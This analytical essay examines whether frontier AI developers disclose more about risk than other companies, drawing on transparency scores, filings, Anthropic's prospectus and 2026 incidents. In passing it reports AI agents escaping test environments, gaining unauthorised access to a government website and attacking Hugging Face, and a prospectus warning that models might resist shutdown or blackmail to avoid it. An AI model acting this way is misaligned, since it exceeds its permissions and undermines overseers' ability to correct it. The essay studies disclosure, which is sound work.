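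Only about a dozen companies build well-known general-purpose AI models, and the ones usually named at the frontier are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. That is too few for a useful regression, because one unusual company can create or remove almost any pattern. The scores, filings and recent events can make an explanation more or less likely, but they aren't enough to estimate the industry effect.

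Frontier developers make most of their risk disclosures in two kinds of document. A *system card*, published with a new model, describes the safeguards added before release and the tests the developer ran, for example to see whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. A *safety framework* covers all of a developer's models. It sets thresholds of dangerous capability and commits the developer to stronger protection for any model that crosses one. The system card partly records whether the developer kept the framework's commitments, but the developer usually writes both documents.

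### Whether frontier developers disclose more about risk

Developers of less capable AI models are a fairer comparison for frontier developers than ordinary software companies are. An ordinary software company publishes nothing like a system card, but nobody expects it to test whether its products can design a pathogen.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on how much they disclose about their main foundation model, a large AI model that many products build on. A developer gets one point for each of 100 kinds of information it makes public. The top three were IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, none of which is a frontier developer. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, but it put the whole cost of its Granite 3 8B model at about $10 million, a tiny sum by frontier standards.

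The total score covers many subjects besides risk, such as water use and data labelers' pay, so the table shows some topics separately. The averages come from the published scores and count Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI as frontier developers.

| Topic | Five frontier developers | Eight other developers |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation of the model's risks | 32% | 33% |
| Safeguards built into the model | 40% | 35% |
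| Monitoring after release | 40% | 45% |
| How the developer acquired its training data | 20% | 38% |
| Computing power used | 9% | 36% |

Frontier developers did about as well as the others on risk and much worse on data and computing power, so their disclosure leans towards safety. Wan and colleagues suggest that copyright lawsuits discourage companies from describing their training data, and that companies may treat computing power as a competitive secret.

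The result for risk depends on which companies are included and how they are grouped. Without IBM, the other developers' average falls from 33% to 23%, and the frontier developers score higher. If the frontier group were instead the five scored companies that belong to the industry's own safety body, Amazon would replace xAI, and the frontier average would be 40%, against 28% for the other developers. Individual frontier developers differ far more than the two groups do. Anthropic and OpenAI score 60%, Google and Meta score 20%, and xAI scores zero.

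Developers' average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025, but this doesn't show that they became less open. For the 2025 edition, Wan and colleagues kept only 9 of the 100 indicators unchanged, replaced 55 with new ones and made several others stricter. The fall in cooperation is easier to interpret. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that 30% of the companies contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74% a year earlier. Microsoft, Nvidia and Apple were among those that declined.

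### AI risk in company filings

Company filings allow a comparison with ordinary businesses. *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2025) covers more than 30,000 annual filings by American listed companies. For 2024, 43% of companies mentioned AI among their risks. The share was highest among software companies, at over 75%, as we'd expect if firms closer to the technology have more to report.

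Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues also read a sample of 50 companies' filings closely. The ten largest technology companies averaged 8 sentences on AI's risks to society, twice as many as a random group of companies. But they also wrote roughly twice as much on legal, competitive and reputational risks. Risks to society made up about a fifth of the total in both groups, so the technology companies' extra disclosure seems to reflect their size more than a special concern with public danger. The ten included Netflix and Tesla as well as Google's parent company, Alphabet, so they are only a rough stand-in for frontier developers.

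None of the 50 companies mentioned dangerous AI capabilities. The technology companies tended to attribute societal risks to misuse by other people, and seldom to their own part in building the systems.

British annual reports give less reason to think that working closely with AI leads companies to disclose its risks. For *The AI Risk Observatory*, Jaworski and Sutton (2026) used a language model to classify 9,821 annual reports by UK companies. In 2025, 41.2% of reports mentioned AI as a risk, and the rate in finance was 47%. Data-infrastructure companies had the lowest rate of any sizeable sector, at 2 of 20 reports, although 11 of the 20 described using AI.

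Size and listing rules seem to matter more in Britain. AI risk appeared in 68.6% of reports from the FTSE 100, the largest listed companies, and in 6.4% of those from AIM, a junior market with lighter rules. Most of these mentions gave little detail, and only 4.3% of all reports described a specific mechanism and gave concrete controls, named systems or targets. But the sample includes no frontier developer, and the set Jaworski and Sutton used to check the language model's output included no data-infrastructure company.

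Anthropic's stock-market prospectus, published on 26 October 2026, is the nearest thing to a direct test. American law requires a company to list the main risks to investors before it sells them shares. Risks take up 93 of the prospectus's 335 pages, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. The annual filings of America's 500 largest companies average about 13 pages on risk, but this comparison exaggerates the difference because companies about to go public commonly list many risks.

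The risks disclosed are more unusual than the length of the disclosure. Anthropic told investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and that models might resist shutdown or use blackmail to avoid it. It also listed a wide range of other risks. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) describes that warning alongside others about the Pentagon and the reputation of the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

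A long list of risks can still understate the most serious one. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the prospectus by a writer on AI, argues that the company mentioned existential risk only briefly, treated most problems of controlling its models as routine, and understated the danger (Mowshowitz, 2026). The prospectus is unusually frank compared with other companies' filings, but it may be restrained compared with what Anthropic's leaders have argued elsewhere. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, has also sold shares to the public, so researchers could compare the two companies' risk sections with those of software firms that went public at about the same size.

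### A safety record that nobody can yet measure

AI has no equivalent of the Toxics Release Inventory. The Partnership on AI, a non-profit, reviewed more than 150 papers, articles, websites and reports about 13 developers (AIhub, *Report on foundation model impacts released*, 2026). Among other practices, it examined whether developers report incidents and breaches of their policies. Such a review measures how open developers are about their failures, not how many they have.

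Failures became much more visible in 2026. Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI all confirmed that AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, had escaped closed test environments. The law firm Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026) cites a report that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents involving agents.

We can't rank the companies by raw counts like these. Suppose one company's agents misbehave 50 times in a month and its monitors catch 40 of the cases, while another's misbehave 100 times and its monitors catch 20. The first company will report twice as many incidents even though its agents misbehaved half as often. To compare the companies, we would also need to know how many hours the agents ran and what they had permission to do, just as pollution researchers need to know a plant's size.

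The same problem affects any attempt to relate disclosure to a developer's record. OpenAI and Anthropic scored well on risk in the transparency index, and many of the known incidents are theirs. xAI scored zero and wasn't among the four companies that confirmed escapes. This pattern fits legitimacy theory, which predicts that companies with worse records disclose more. But it would also appear if all the companies had similar records and some looked harder for failures or were readier to admit them. Most of the known incidents also happened after the index scores were given, so those incidents can't have caused the scores.

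Jaworski and Sutton found descriptions of harm that AI had actually caused in only four of the 9,821 annual reports they studied. They think this is more because companies report incidents elsewhere than because incidents are rare.

Outsiders sometimes report failures first. Australia's prime minister announced on 23 September 2026 that in June an OpenAI agent had gained unauthorised access to a government website with health statistics. His government later called the company's disclosure inadequate. A record built from such cases would favour companies whose agents failed where nobody was watching.

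Outside evaluators would provide a better measure if they gave every developer's models the same tests and saw the same kinds of internal logs. Anthropic promised in September to give outside evaluators permanent access equivalent to an employee's, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). If other developers did the same and the evaluators published comparable results, researchers could begin to examine whether companies with worse records disclose more or less.

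Compulsory incident reports could also help, depending on how governments use them. The Australian government has announced plans to require frontier developers to report incidents rapidly. The law firm Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the announcement didn't address limits on how officials could use the reports. If a company expects its reports to become evidence against it, it has a reason to look less carefully for incidents.

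### Whether one developer's failure costs the others

The share-price test that Barnett and King applied to chemical companies would be hard to repeat for AI because it needs many listed firms and many separate accidents. Alphabet and Meta are listed, but most of their revenue comes from advertising. If AI accounts for a tenth of a company's value and a rival's scandal cuts that part by 5%, the company's shares should fall by 0.5%, which an ordinary day's trading can easily hide.

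Fewer of the companies that depend most on AI have share prices to study. OpenAI was still private in the autumn of 2026. Anthropic planned to list on Nasdaq, possibly in the week before Thanksgiving, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. Its reported valuation was between $1.5 trillion and $2 trillion, only weeks after the run of disclosures about escaped agents. Investors had evidently not abandoned the industry, though the valuation might have been higher without the incidents.

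Government responses are stronger evidence that one company's failure can affect the rest. On 10 November 2026, Australia published the recommendations of its review of the incident in which OpenAI's agent entered the website, and announced binding duties for every frontier developer operating in the country. According to Piper Alderman, these include security controls, independent evaluation, rapid incident reports and published safety frameworks, with significant penalties for companies that don't comply.

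This is a spillover, but it doesn't prove that the developers share a reputation. The Australian government may have concluded that they all had the same technical problem, which was reasonable after four of them had confirmed escapes. A law that applies to everyone is also simpler to write than one aimed at a single company.

The American evidence is more ambiguous. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer-protection and competition law, confirmed an industry-wide inquiry on 30 September, according to Reuters's *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). The inquiry looks like another sanction for the whole industry, but Axios's *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (2026) reports that it began before OpenAI disclosed its best-known incident, an attack by its agents on the software platform Hugging Face, so that disclosure can't have prompted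 it.

Officials can also single out one company. Florida asked a court to restrict OpenAI's future model development in a child-safety lawsuit, according to the law firm TLT (2026). If courts and regulators usually targeted individual companies, careless developers would be less of a risk to careful ones.

Local opposition to data centres may affect all the developers alike. Anthropic told investors that this resistance had become more organised and coordinated across jurisdictions. A town council may know little about which company has the better safety record. It may also object only to a data centre's noise and its use of water and electricity, in which case incidents at AI laboratories would make no difference. Comparing planning decisions before and after the 2026 disclosures would help to show whether such incidents influence councils.

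It is unclear how well outsiders can tell the developers apart. Far more people know the names ChatGPT and Claude than could have named a maker of industrial gases in 1985. But almost nobody outside an AI company can see how it tests its models, so people could still judge a well-known company by their view of the whole industry.

### What the developers do together

The Frontier Model Forum is the industry's main joint body. Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft founded it in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. It is a non-profit funded by members' fees, has a board of members' representatives and does not lobby.

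The Forum admits only developers of frontier models, which it defines by capability. A general-purpose model qualifies if it outperforms every model widely deployed for at least 12 months, either on ordinary benchmarks or on tests of dangerous capability. A developer can therefore be up to a year behind the leader and still qualify. The founders' original announcement also asked for a strong commitment to safety, but a company can profess one without showing a good safety record. The mining council's admission panel, by contrast, considers whether an applicant could damage the other members' reputation.

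The Frontier Model Forum publishes technical reports on subjects such as testing models for help with weapons or cyberattacks. These reports describe emerging practice across the industry and don't compare members. The Forum also arranges for members to share information privately about threats and weaknesses. This partly resembles the nuclear operators' confidential evaluations, but nobody visits the members to evaluate them. The Forum's public description mentions no inspections or penalties.

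In *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, Oxford researchers Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025) drew eight lessons from nuclear power and aviation and argued that voluntary initiatives can use firms' own expertise. That seems right, but they chose two industries in which voluntary bodies had been key to improving safety. Successful cases can show how a voluntary body might work, but not how often one does. Voluntary initiatives in the chemical industry had much more mixed results.

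The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported in September 2026 that three of the Forum's founders hoped to launch a standards body by early 2027, provisionally called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. According to Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL, OpenAI, Anthropic Are Reportedly Building Their Own AI Safety Watchdog*, the body would support outside testing before release, write guidelines for reporting incidents, set qualifications for auditors and define what the developers' voluntary promises mean in practice. Unlike the Forum's reports, these functions could make companies' disclosures comparable.

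The planned body would have to work without government backing, at least at first. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, reported that the plan was modeled on FINRA, through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves. FINRA can fine brokers or expel them from the business because the law backs it and a federal agency supervises it. The AI companies had also wanted federal oversight, but the White House told them to agree among themselves first.

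Membership may be the hardest question to settle. 李 reports in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, an article in a Chinese financial news outlet, that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had not yet decided who could join their planned AI safety organization. They didn't expect the first evaluations to include Meta or many developers of open models, which anyone can download and run. If the founders were motivated by shared reputation, they should want the least careful developers to join. Leaving competitors out fits better with a wish to look different from them or, as some critics fear, to make it harder for them to compete.

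Talk of a joint slowdown has a similar problem. On 12 September Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier", an essay proposing outside evaluators, common standards among developers and cooperation between governments. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly supported it, while Mark Zuckerberg of Meta argued that developers already had good reasons to move at a safe pace. Discussions about a standards body had begun before the essay, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*.

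A company gives up almost nothing by making an endorsement, so Anthropic's prospectus gives a better idea of how far it will go alone. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as committing Anthropic to using outside evaluators, but to slowing down only if the rest of the industry does. Anthropic also told investors that it would lose to its rivals unless it used its own models to speed up research on their successors. This is the incentive problem in a commons. Each company might prefer that everyone slowed down, but would lose the most if it slowed down first.

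Competition law makes an agreement among developers harder. Amodei asked for a narrow exemption so that they could coordinate on safety standards. Andrew Ferguson, the head of the Federal Trade Commission, said he was "deeply suspicious" of such requests, because large companies could use the rules to keep out smaller ones.

The White House took a different approach at the end of September. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord that covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord has no legal force. Meta signed it despite Zuckerberg's objections to coordination. This suggests that the accord required little of Meta, or that refusing the president seemed risky.

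| Arrangement | Who takes part | Outside check | Penalty for falling short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | Developers whose models pass a capability test | None in its public description | None in its public description |
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI (planned) | Undecided | Standards for outside testers and auditors | None reported |
| White House accord | Six companies that signed | Outside auditors | None in law |

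Frontier developers act together, and more of them are willing to discuss outside checks than chemical firms were in the first years of their industry's programme. But they have no way to punish a member. The nuclear operators could rely on a regulator that could close a plant, and the mining council could point to investors who were asking the same questions. An AI developer that ignored the Forum's advice could still train and sell its models.

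### Law, customers, recruits and advertising

Developers would disclose some of this even if they did not care about the industry's reputation, because the law requires it. The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on developers of general-purpose models. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and to report on each new frontier model. New York's similar law takes effect in January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). The California law applies to models trained with very large amounts of computing power, so it directly creates a difference in disclosure between frontier developers and other AI companies.

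But legal duties can't explain how the practice began. OpenAI published a system card for GPT-4 in March 2023, and Anthropic adopted its first safety framework that September, two years before California passed its law. The companies may have hoped to influence or delay regulation, as Nash suspected trade associations of doing with their environmental codes. Now that the law requires a framework, having one will be weaker evidence of a company's motives than what the company includes beyond the legal minimum.

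Pressure from business customers is another plausible cause of disclosure. In the transparency index, the four developers that sell mainly to other businesses averaged about 68 points, against about 28 for the other nine. The gap was largest in disclosure about data and other inputs, which is consistent with this explanation, since a bank that builds a product on someone else's model has reasons to ask where the training data came from. However, all four wrote their own reports for the index, and companies that did so tended to score higher. Amazon, one of the four, scored only 39. One company refused to take part because it considered this kind of transparency inappropriate for a business that sells to other businesses.

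Customer demand also doesn't easily explain the most unusual disclosures. A bank may want to know whether a model leaks personal data, but it has less use for a test of whether the model could help someone make a pathogen. If customers were the main audience, we'd expect system cards to concentrate on reliability, privacy and where the data came from.

Recruitment might better explain the emphasis on extreme risks. Researchers who worry about AI may prefer an employer that publishes its test results and promises to act on them, and such researchers are scarce. This idea is reasonable but largely untested. If a company weakened its safety framework and then lost more staff to rivals or had more job offers refused, that would be some evidence for it.

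Critics also suspect that warnings about risk double as advertising. A model that could help someone hack a bank must be very good at programming, so warning about that risk also promotes the model's abilities. Oil companies can't advertise this way, because the risk of a large spill doesn't suggest that their petrol is better. Anthropic's prospectus warns of catastrophe and also claims that Claude has had "the fastest enterprise adoption of any technology in history."

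If Mowshowitz is right that the prospectus plays the danger down, it also fits poorly with the advertising explanation. Investors pay for capability, so a company that used danger to advertise should have emphasised it to them. According to a Wall Street Journal report cited by International Business Times, Anthropic also warned that it might be unable to insure against a catastrophic incident, which few investors would find attractive.

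If developers disclose risks mainly to advertise, they should readily report flattering risks, such as a dangerously capable model, and be slow to admit embarrassing failures, such as a safeguard that failed through carelessness. OpenAI's inadequate disclosure in the Australian case fits this prediction. But a company could also disclose inadequately because it hadn't understood what its agent had done, or because its lawyers had advised it to wait.
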